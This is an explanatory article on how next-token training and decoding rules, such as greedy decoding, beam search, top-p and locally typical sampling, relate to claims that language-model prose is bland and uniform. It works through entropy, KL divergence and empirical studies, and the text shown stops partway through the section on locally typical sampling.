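# Next-Token Prediction and the Predictable Prose of Language Models

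## How language models are trained and how they produce text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Companies train them on very large collections of writing, and people use them to draft everything from emails to fiction. Their prose is grammatical and fluent, but many readers find it bland and predictable, and notice that one answer reads much like another. A common explanation is that a system trained to predict the next word will naturally write predictable words.

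In training, a language model predicts text that already exists. Predictability is a property of the text the model writes later, after several more steps. Explaining predictable prose by next-token prediction is attractive partly because "predict" and "predictable" sound like one idea.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most tokens are whole words in English, but they tend to be shorter in other languages. For example, the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in the 12 words of the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The fixed list of tokens a model can use, called its vocabulary, usually has tens of thousands of entries.

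Given some opening text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In the textbook's example, cut down to a vocabulary of four words, the opening is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities, which always add up to 1, form the probability distribution over the next token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, advises against the phrase "predict the next best word" because the network outputs the whole distribution, and picking one word from it is a separate step with its own rules.

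Next-token probabilities also fix the probability of a complete text. By the chain rule of probability, one multiplies them together, each conditional on everything before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Here w₁ to w_T are the tokens of the text, and the bar means "given". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, too many to store a probability for each. The chain rule makes storing them unnecessary, since the probability of any such text can be calculated from a hundred next-token distributions.

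### Surprisal, loss, entropy and perplexity

In the late 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon devised a game in which a player guesses a hidden text one letter at a time and is told the right letter after each miss. Players miss most often at the beginnings of words and wherever the text could continue in many ways. Surprisal measures how hard a token is to predict, and is defined as minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave the token. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

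A small model from Jurafsky and Martin shows the arithmetic. It rests on counts from 9,332 questions that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, California, and it looks only at the one word before, where a large language model takes in everything that precedes. Here is the request "i want english food", with a marker for the end of the sentence counted as a token:

| Token | Word before it | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
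|---|---|---|---|
| i | (start) | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| want | i | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| english | want | 0.0011 | 9.8 |
| food | english | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (end) | food | 0.68 | 0.6 |

The total is 15 bits, or 3 bits per token, and one word accounts for about two thirds of it. Replacing "english" with "chinese" lowers the average to about 2.5 bits. The two sentences are equally plain English, but people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often, and the model's counts reflect that. Surprisal depends on both the text and the model, so a claim that a piece of prose is "probable" is incomplete without the name of the model used to score it.

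The average surprisal per token is also the quantity that training reduces. Researchers call it the next-token loss, or cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/T) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)]

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal (2 to that power, if surprisal is measured in bits) and can be read as a number of equally likely options. The English-food request has a perplexity of 8, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. In another of the textbook's examples, Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million words that the models had not seen. Perplexity was 962 for a model that ignored context, 170 for one that used the preceding word and 109 for one that used the preceding two. Since all three were tested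 on the same articles, the differences came from the models, which shows that a low perplexity can reflect either a better model or more predictable text.

Entropy describes the distribution before anyone has picked a token. It is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from the distribution itself:

H = −Σ p log p

For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", the entropy is about 1.75 bits, close to the 2 bits it would be if all four were equally likely. If the model had given "all" a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the entropy would be about a quarter of a bit. High entropy means that several continuations are plausible. Over a long run of text, no model's average loss can fall below the entropy of the text's source. Even a perfect model of English would have a loss well above zero, because at many points a writer could have continued in several ways.

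### The stages of training

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. For openly documented models, most of this text comes from Common Crawl, a series of web snapshots, from which developers filter out duplicates, boilerplate and some unwanted content. At each position, the network receives the true preceding tokens and computes a probability distribution for the next one. Jurafsky and Martin define the loss at that position as the negative log of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. At the next position, the network again receives the real text, even if it had given most of the probability to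 other tokens. The model therefore generates no text of its own during pre-training.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. An early GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a reasonable continuation if the prompt is one line in a list of exercises. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

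The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a good response, and train the model to predict the response. This dataset is much smaller than the web text the model was first trained on. The loss is still next-token loss, but it now counts only the tokens of the response.

Preference optimisation also changes the objective. People, or another language model, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes fine-tuning, which has a curated answer as its target, from preference optimisation, which has a ranking of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model that estimates what raters would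 prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. The standard case is mathematics, where the model produces a solution and receives a reward if the answer is right. Developers also use requests with formal constraints. One example in the textbook is a request for an essay on aluminium cans that has more than 30 sentences and includes the words "waste", "material" and "meal". The program checks only the length and the keywords, so the quality of the essay doesn't affect the reward.

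Companies with closed models disclose little about their training, but open projects confirm the general order. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a given text was in a model's training data, documents a pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a rule-based checker. "Next-token predictor" accurately describes how all these models operate, but only partly describes how developers train them. Pre-training and fine-tuning reward a model for giving high probability to existing text, while preference optimisation and reinforcement learning reward it for whole answers that a rater approves of or that pass a program's check.

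### From probabilities to text

A decoding rule turns the trained model's distributions into text. When a user types a question, the software places it after any standing instructions from the developer, splits the combined text into tokens and runs the network once. The decoding rule picks one token from the resulting distribution. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the rule picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

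The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. After "So long and thanks for" it would write "all" every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in 44 per cent of runs and "that" in 8 per cent. Aboulalaâ points out that, by the chain rule, drawing one token at a time from the unaltered distributions gives an exact random draw from the model's distribution over whole texts. Deployed systems usually sample, but often from an altered distribution. Developers sharpen or flatten it with a setting called temperature and truncate it by removing unlikely tokens.

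Jurafsky and Martin write in their textbook that greedy decoding picks extremely predictable tokens, which makes the text "generic and often quite repetitive", and that for this reason people do not use it in practice with large language models. This criticism applies to the decoding rule. The same trained model, with the same next-token loss, would write differently under sampling.

### The argument from prediction to uniform prose

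In popular discussion, the argument is rarely longer than a sentence. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (May 2026), Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California described people getting used to an "idealized, very predictable form of language". In the same article, Alex Mahadevan, who teaches about AI at the Poynter Institute for Media Studies, called AI writing "soulless" and "mediocre".

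In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in a cognitive science journal, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that a language model's basic objective is to master the statistical regularities of language, and that this objective remains the main driver of its behaviour even after fine-tuning and RLHF. Training favours patterns that are frequent and generalise easily, and smooths over rarer ones. At scale, they argue, this produces a system that "privileges central tendencies while marginalizing rare expressions", so both wording and ideas converge.

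Spelled out in full, the common argument needs four premises:

- (A) Next-token loss teaches a model to favour the commonest continuation.
- (B) Models in use write text that is more probable than what people write.
- (C) More probable prose is worse by the standards writers hold.
- (D) Texts that are each probable will resemble one another.

Sourati and colleagues most clearly endorse A and a conclusion close to the one D would support. They are more guarded about C, since they accept that some standardisation helps people coordinate and can reduce bias against speakers of nonstandard dialects. Besides the next-token loss, they blame training data that over-represents dominant languages and viewpoints, reinforcement learning that reduces stylistic variety, and a feedback loop in which people absorb the models' habits and then write the next generation of training data. All of these causes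 could operate at once, but because there are several, the extensive evidence of uniform output that Sourati and colleagues have gathered cannot by itself show that next-token prediction is the cause. Specialists also describe the later stages of training differently: the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, credits preference tuning with making a model "richer and more flexible".

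Researchers can test each premise separately, using different evidence for each. To test A, they can examine the mathematics of the loss and the behaviour of base models before post-training. To test B, they must score human and machine text with the same named model and compare the surprisals. C depends on the judgements of readers and writers, and the answer may well differ between a contract and a short story. D requires comparisons across a whole collection of texts, because no single text can show it. A recipe and a weather report are both easy to predict but very different from each other, while a thousand stories that all open with the same improbable image would be very similar.

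## What minimising next-token loss rewards

Simple arithmetic is enough to test premise A, the claim that next-token loss teaches a model to favour the commonest continuation. Suppose that after a line of dialogue novelists write "said" 70 per cent of the time, "replied" 20 per cent and "growled" 10 per cent, and that nothing earlier in the text gives away which verb is coming. A model that gives the three verbs exactly these probabilities has an average loss of

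−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. A model could instead give "said", the most common verb, a probability of 98 per cent and the other two verbs 1 per cent each. When the novelist wrote "said", this model's loss would be 0.02 nats, against 0.36 for a model that gives "said" 70 per cent. In the other 30 per cent of cases its loss would be 4.6 nats, making its average loss about 1.40. Training would push its probabilities back towards 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

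Next-token loss scores the model's whole probability distribution rather than a single guess, so always predicting "said" is not the best strategy. Premise A would be correct if the model had to name one verb each time and scored a point for each right answer. It should then always name "said", which would be right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing each verb as often as novelists use it would be right only 54 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²).

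### Entropy plus divergence

The same reasoning works for any data. Write p for the distribution of the data and q for the model's. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ p log q = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which is 0.80 nats for the verbs and does not depend on the model. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and is about 0.59 nats for the model that overweights "said". The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the data, including the 0.1 probability of "growled".

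A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected result only by reporting the true probabilities. Aboulalaâ notes that logarithmic loss is essentially the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the event that happened. Under this loss, by the chain rule, fitting the distribution over whole texts is the same task as fitting every next-token distribution at once, with each context weighted by how often it occurs.

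### Why the loss spreads probability widely

KL divergence gives different answers in its two directions. Forward KL, the one in next-token loss, averages over what writers wrote. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages over what the model would write. Here are both for the verbs, with a third model added that treats the verbs as equally likely:

| Model | said | replied | growled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
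|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the data | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leans on "said" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Even | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The same model is best by both forward and reverse KL, but the two bad models rank differently. By forward KL, the even model is much better than the one that favours "said", but by reverse KL it is slightly worse.

Forward KL penalises a model heavily for giving too little probability to words that occur in the data, but only lightly for giving some to words that don't. If a model gave "growled" a probability of zero, a single "growled" in the data would make the loss infinite. A model that put 1 per cent of its probability on verbs no novelist would use there, and kept the rest in the right proportions, would add only about 0.01 nats to its loss. An imperfect model trained this way should therefore tend to spread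 its probability too widely. Some spreading is useful, because a model that reproduced the training corpus exactly could only recite it. Aboulalaâ argues that a neural network cannot raise the probability of the texts it trains on without also raising that of similar texts, and that this is how it writes new sentences.

*MIXCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found signs of over-spreading in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. On average, GPT-2 gave human text a higher probability than text sampled from its own unaltered distributions. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the size of its error is weak evidence about theirs. The paper also explains that a model trained only on reverse cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the model's output under the human distribution, would end up producing the single most likely text every time. That is close to the behaviour premise A attributes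 to next-token prediction, but it comes from a different objective.

### A bound on repetition

Low loss also limits how repetitive a model can be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure repetition by collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide. For the novelists' verbs it is 0.54, the same sum as the score of the player who guessed in proportion. For the model that leans on "said" it is 0.96. Writing C for collision probability, their theorem is:

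|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

In the verb example the gap is 0.42, and the bound allows up to √0.59, or about 0.77. The theorem also covers partial resemblance, because any similarity score between 0 and 1 can replace the exact match.

The proof uses the fact that collision probability is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 over pairs of independent responses. Such an average can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality caps that distance at the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence for a pair of independent responses is twice that for one response, so the collision probabilities differ by at most √KL, where KL is the divergence for one response.

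For a single choice, this bound rules out a model with near-perfect loss that is also badly repetitive. The bound is much weaker for long responses, because the KL divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences at all its tokens. Two collision probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when this sum is below one nat. For a 500-token response, that means an average excess loss below 0.002 nats per token. Skobelev and colleagues did not estimate the sum for the long outputs in their experiments.

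They also work out which way an imperfect model errs. Let R be the model's collision probability divided by the data's. R is 1 when the variety matches, above 1 when the model repeats itself too much (mode collapse) and below 1 when it varies too much (over-dispersion). If one trains the same model many times on fresh samples of the data, the average R for a given context is:

R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p)

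Variance is the amount by which the learned probabilities differ from run to run, and it always raises R. Suppose three words are equally common and a learner that estimates probabilities by counting sees only six examples. It might count 4, 1 and 1 in one sample and 1, 4 and 1 in another. Averaged over many samples, each word still gets a third of the probability, but each of these two samples gives a collision probability of 0.5 instead of 0.33. Bias is the difference between the average learned distribution and the data, and its square also always raises R. Alignment measures whether the bias falls on the words that are common in the data. It is positive if the average model gives those words too much probability and negative if it gives them too little.

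Premise A amounts to the claim that alignment is always positive, but the loss does not determine its sign. Variance gives premise A some support, because it makes a model trained on little data more repetitive even though the loss favours no word. This effect shrinks as the data grows.

### Three experiments on variety

Skobelev and colleagues first measured each term directly, using two artificial languages whose exact probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes. In one language, the models started from random settings. They were over-dispersed with the least data and somewhat too repetitive at most larger sizes. In the other language, the researchers first trained each model to favour 32 common tokens. After 500 training sequences, these models had a collision probability about four and a half times that of the language, and variance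 accounted for nearly all of the excess. Alignment was positive only from about 2,300 to 21,500 sequences, where it explained at most 31 per cent of the excess. In both languages, more data eventually brought the models' collision probability closer to that of the language.

The second experiment used people's answers to the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. The researchers gave four models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families a demographic profile and a multiple-choice question, then compared the models' answer probabilities with the answers of people who fitted the profile. Before any training on the surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much more uniform than the respondents'. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had a median ratio close to 1.

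The researchers then fine-tuned the models on survey answers with ordinary next-token loss. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10 per cent of the human level. Training on fewer examples could make the results worse. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. The improvement also held for respondents excluded entirely from training, with final ratios of 1.03 to 1.08.

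In the third experiment the models wrote Python programs for programming-contest problems. Identical programs are too rare to count, so the researchers scored the similarity of the programs' structure and compared it with that of accepted human solutions to the same problem. These are the median ratios before and after fine-tuning on human solutions:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 |
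| Gemma 3, 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The Qwen models began with more variety than the human programmers and lost some of it. The comparison leaves out programs with invalid syntax, which matters most for the larger Qwen model because only 13.5 per cent of its programs were valid at the start. The two Qwen models also ran with different default settings, so the "before" column is a poor basis for comparing models.

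All four models had already been through instruction tuning, so their narrow survey answers at the start cannot show what pre-training alone produces. The experiments show that further training on next-token loss can widen or narrow the range of a model's output, depending on where the model starts and how much data it gets. Multiple-choice answers and code are very different from literary prose, but the theorem does not depend on the kind of text.

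Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, find that fine-tuning narrows the range of what a model generates, across several models and benchmarks. They attribute this to models neglecting low-frequency patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting what they knew before. This is compatible with the more encouraging finding above, because a model can move closer to its fine-tuning data and still lose breadth if that data is narrower than what the model could write before. Qwen3.5-2B's early drop in variety shows that a small dataset can also cause such a loss by itself.

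### Longer passages

Minimising next-token loss makes longer passages of a model's output resemble real text, not just individual words. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows this using a tester, a program that reads the opening of a real document and the next k tokens, and judges whether those tokens came from the document or from the model. The tester can be any program up to a given size, so it could check grammar, follow an argument or look for a stock phrase. Its advantage is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than the real ones. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the loss yields a model against which no such tester has more than a small advantage. The size of the model has to grow with k, but not with the length of the document.

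The proof turns any successful tester into a way of lowering the loss. If a tester has advantage α, we can multiply the probability of every continuation it flags by e^(−α) and rescale the rest. Doing this on well-chosen blocks of the text lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token. If training a slightly larger network fails to lower the loss by that much, we can rule out such a tester without knowing what it would look for.

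For style, this means that a model that uses a stock phrase more often than its training data does could reach a lower loss. But the guaranteed reduction can be tiny. If passages are 50 tokens long and a tester flags the model's passages 10 percentage points more often than those of real writers, the guaranteed reduction is 0.00005 nats per token. A habit that readers notice quickly may therefore barely affect the average loss.

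The theorem also has conditions that real training does not meet. Cao and Vempala prove it for recurrent neural networks, which read a text token by token and carry a memory forward, while current large models are transformers, which look back over the whole context at once. They also assume that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The tester always starts from a real document, so the result does not show how errors build up when a model continues its own output at length. Some texts are also too hard for any efficient next-token predictor. A person who chose the primes first can easily finish the sentence "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", but a model that works from left to right has to factor the number.

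### Rare text and imperfect training

The best case for premise A starts from these gaps between theory and practice. Real models have limited data and capacity, and common words count for most in the average loss. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that enlarging a model's token vocabulary reduced its loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and increased it on the 20,000 rarest, yet the overall loss still fell.

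Models also learn rare words late. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than a hundred training runs. The largest model had 6 billion parameters, and the longest run used 300 billion tokens. The loss on a given token usually stays high for a while, drops over a short interval and then levels off. The drop tends to come later for rare tokens than for frequent ones, and for some it had not come by the end of training.

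*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle rare words by swapping words between sentences. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "The cat is sleeping on the mat" than to "The boat is sleeping on the mat". It tested 16 small models trained on 10 million or 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a child hears than to the amount used to train a commercial model. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on rare words than on frequent ones for the models trained on 10 million words, and about 16 points lower for those trained on 100 million.

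All this supports a weaker version of premise A, in which trained models handle rare language badly. The probability missing from rare language has to go somewhere, but it doesn't necessarily go to common language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, traced where it goes. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained one model on web text and treated its output as a language in which they could calculate the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from that language.

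The new models underestimated the probability of fresh sentences, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. They overestimated the probability of ill-formed sentences, which LeBrun and colleagues made by corrupting real ones, but did not give the missing probability to the most common sentences. More training data reduced the problem without removing it. One would expect this pattern from forward KL, and it makes raw samples stranger than human text, not blander. The models were small by current standards, so the remaining error in a large one may be much smaller.

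### A model of many writers

Another argument for premise A is that a model may write like an average of many writers. It learns from millions of them, each with one style, and a request for a short story doesn't indicate which of them to follow.

The verb example can be extended to test this. Suppose half the novelists write plainly and half colourfully:

| Writers | said | replied | growled |
|---|---|---|---|
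| Plain | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Colourful | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Both together | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A model that can't tell the two groups apart gets its lowest loss, 0.80 nats, from the bottom row. If it could always tell them apart, its average loss would be about 0.63. Next-token loss therefore rewards a model for working out what kind of writer it is reading.

Real authors differ enough for this to matter. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, each on the books of one of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. When they tested the models on a book none had seen, the model trained on its author's other books always had the lowest loss. Hiding either the content words or the function words, such as "the" and "of", made the models worse at telling authors apart,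 so both carry some of the style.

A model can also use its own output as evidence about the writer. Once it has written "growled", the odds are 19 to 1 that the writer is a colourful one, and the probability of another "growled" rises from 10 to 18 per cent. If it writes "said" instead, that probability falls from 10 to about 7 per cent. Repeated sampling therefore tends to produce some stories that are plain throughout and others that are colourful throughout.

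Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets even where they contradicted each other. Each article had one author, who was not named in the training data. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second and 36 per cent only the third. Halfway through an article, the network's internal state predicted the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. Andreas cautions that real models infer their authors less cleanly, and he gives examples of text that contradicts itself, which is a different fault from being average.

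A prompt can also narrow the mixture directly. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, describes a model's style as a mixture of the styles of the writers in its training data, and suggests that asking for an answer in the style of a named person might be enough to isolate one. Without such a request, a model that has learned the mixture perfectly will vary across many stories as much as those writers do. If the training data over-represents some kinds of writer, the stories will too, but that is a fault in the data.

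Sampling from a mixture keeps the minority styles, but always choosing the most probable option can erase them. *Transcendence* (2024) illustrates this with two experts. One usually chooses a bad option on the left and the other a bad option on the right, but both give some probability to a good option in the middle. Averaging their probabilities can make the middle option the likeliest, and sharpening the average then turns it into something like a majority vote. This helps when one answer is right. But in the verb example, greedy decoding writes "said" every time and never "growled", even when the text so far is plainly by a colourful writer and the model has learned exactly how often novelists use each verb.

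## The most probable text and typical text

For a single verb, the most likely choice is also the usual one, but the most probable whole text is often one that the source almost never produces. Whether a model's prose is more probable than people's (premise B) therefore depends heavily on whether the decoding rule samples from the model or searches for its most probable text.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

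Meister, Wiher and colleagues introduce the idea in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If we toss it 100 times, the most likely sequence is 100 heads in a row, because heads is the more likely result on every toss. But the probability of that sequence is only 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 in 10²³, and about 97 per cent of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

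| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of this many heads | Surprisal of one sequence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 74 |
| 70 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.010 | 91 |
| 60 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.081 | 97 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.010 | 103 |

If a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is tossed 100 times, a run of all heads is about 11 million times likelier than any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many sequences with 60 heads that together they account for 8 per cent of all runs. The entropy of one toss is 0.97 bits, so a run of 100 carries 97 bits on average. Nearly all runs come close to that figure, but a run of all heads carries only 74 bits.

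Shannon generalized this in 1948. The typical set of a source contains every sequence of a given length whose average surprisal per symbol is within a small chosen margin of the source's entropy. As the sequences get longer, the chance that the source produces a member of this set approaches 1, however small the margin. The members all have roughly the same probability. The all-heads sequence is outside the set for any reasonably small margin, because its average surprisal is 0.74 bits per toss.

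Shannon's theorem assumes a source whose statistics stay the same over time and show up fully in any sufficiently long sample. Meister and colleagues note that language models don't strictly meet these assumptions, since they can use very long contexts and stop at an end marker. Even without the theorem, if a model matched human writing perfectly, texts sampled from its unaltered distribution would have the same average surprisal as human texts.

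### Searching for the most probable text

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable text, because a likely first word can lead to unlikely continuations. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts. At each step, it extends each one by every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. A wider beam, which keeps more partial texts, makes the search more thorough.

Beam search was long the standard method in machine translation, but a more thorough search sometimes gave worse translations. As Meister and colleagues recount, Stahlberg and Byrne reported in 2019 that a translation model's most probable output was often an empty string. The probability of a text is a product of numbers below 1, so each further token lowers it. Even a small probability of stopping immediately can therefore exceed the probability of any one good translation.

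In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem in open-ended writing. They gave a version of GPT-2 the openings of web documents it had not seen in training, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule. They then scored the continuations and the human originals with the same model, and counted how often a text ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

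| Text | Perplexity | Bits per token | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 3.6 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.6 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 0.6 | 28.94% |
| Unaltered sampling | 22.73 | 4.5 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 3.7 | 0.36% |

Given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search produced the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico and then repeated it until the text ended. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made another more probable, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. After a few repetitions, each token has almost no surprisal, so a decoding rule that looks for high probability keeps repeating the phrase.

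Human writing, by contrast, "rarely remains in a high probability zone for multiple consecutive time steps", the researchers wrote. After a few predictable words, people usually choose one that is less predictable and more informative.

Unaltered sampling erred in the opposite direction, with a perplexity almost twice that of human text. We would expect this over-spreading from an imperfect model trained on forward KL. The samples were typical of GPT-2, but GPT-2's entropy was too high. Holtzman and colleagues found these samples incoherent. To fix this, they proposed top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens at each step. For this one model, premise B is true under greedy decoding and beam search, false under unaltered sampling, and very slightly false under top-p at 0.95.

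Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, found that in a smaller GPT-2 the share of repeated tokens fell almost in a straight line as the average surprisal of the text rose. For a given model, texts with the same average surprisal were about equally repetitive, whichever sampling rule had produced them. Repetition of longer phrases almost vanished above about 3 bits per token. Strict sampling settings could make a text increasingly predictable as it went on, which the paper calls the boredom trap, while loose ones could make it drift into incoherence.

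### The likelihood trap

Premise C is about quality in general, not just obvious faults like loops. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 passages from GPT-2, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities. Each passage was 30 tokens long, so length could not affect the comparison.

Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of −58.09 for the whole passage, then fell. That is about 2.8 bits per token, assuming the usual natural logarithm. One continuation of a football report, with a log-probability of −14, mostly repeated the prompt. Another, at −74, read like ordinary sports writing. At −229, a continuation of a different prompt broke down into strings of letters. Zhang and colleagues call the fall in quality at the highest probabilities the likelihood trap.

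Less than 0.5 per cent of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, so ordinary sampling almost never reached the trap. As with the coin, the texts there are individually very probable but too few to turn up often. Across most of the range that sampling reaches, more probable passages got better ratings, which is the opposite of premise C. The exact turning point is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from only 100 passages by one model.

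They also tested whether probability was a good guide to quality once the trap was avoided. Their method favoured highly probable whole passages but rejected any whose probability was beyond the turning point. It did worse than ordinary token-by-token sampling rules, so avoiding the trap was not enough to make probability a good target.

### Quality near the entropy

To explain why quality peaks at intermediate probability, Meister and colleagues proposed that text seems human when it carries about as much information as people expect, which they take to be close to the entropy of the language. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow.

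The researchers tested the idea on stories from GPT-2 and news summaries from another model, BART, using several decoding rules. Five people rated each of more than 3,000 texts. For each prompt, the researchers drew 100 samples from the model and used their average surprisal to estimate its entropy. The surprisal of human texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around this estimate, while the worst-rated stories were mostly far more probable. Texts with surprisal within one standard deviation of the entropy scored significantly higher than the rest.

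There is strong evidence that text can be too probable, but little evidence on whether it can be too surprising, because fewer than 5 per cent of the rated texts were much less probable than expected from the entropy. A text can also be near the entropy and still be bad. Unaltered samples from a model are near its entropy by construction, and those in the study by Holtzman and colleagues were often incoherent.

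### Locally typical sampling

In linguistics, the uniform information density hypothesis holds that speakers spread information fairly evenly over what they say, avoiding words that carry very much or very little. Such speech is efficient and less likely to be misunderstood. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) turned this into a condition that every word's surprisal be close to the entropy of the choice at that point. This is stricter than Shannon's typical set, which constrains only the average surprisal of a sequence.

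Their sampling rule works in four steps:

1. Compute the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. Rank the tokens by how far their surprisal is from that entropy.
3. Keep the closest tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, τ.
4. Sample from the tokens kept, in proportion to their probabilities.

After "So long and thanks for", the entropy was 1.75 bits. The surprisals were 1.2 bits for "all", 1.6 for "the", 2.7 for "your" and 3.6 for "that". The surprisal of "the", which has a probability of 0.33, is closest to the entropy. With τ at 0.2, the rule keeps only "the" and discards "all", the most probable token. With τ at 0.9, it keeps "the", "all" and "your", the same tokens that top-p sampling would keep at 0.9.

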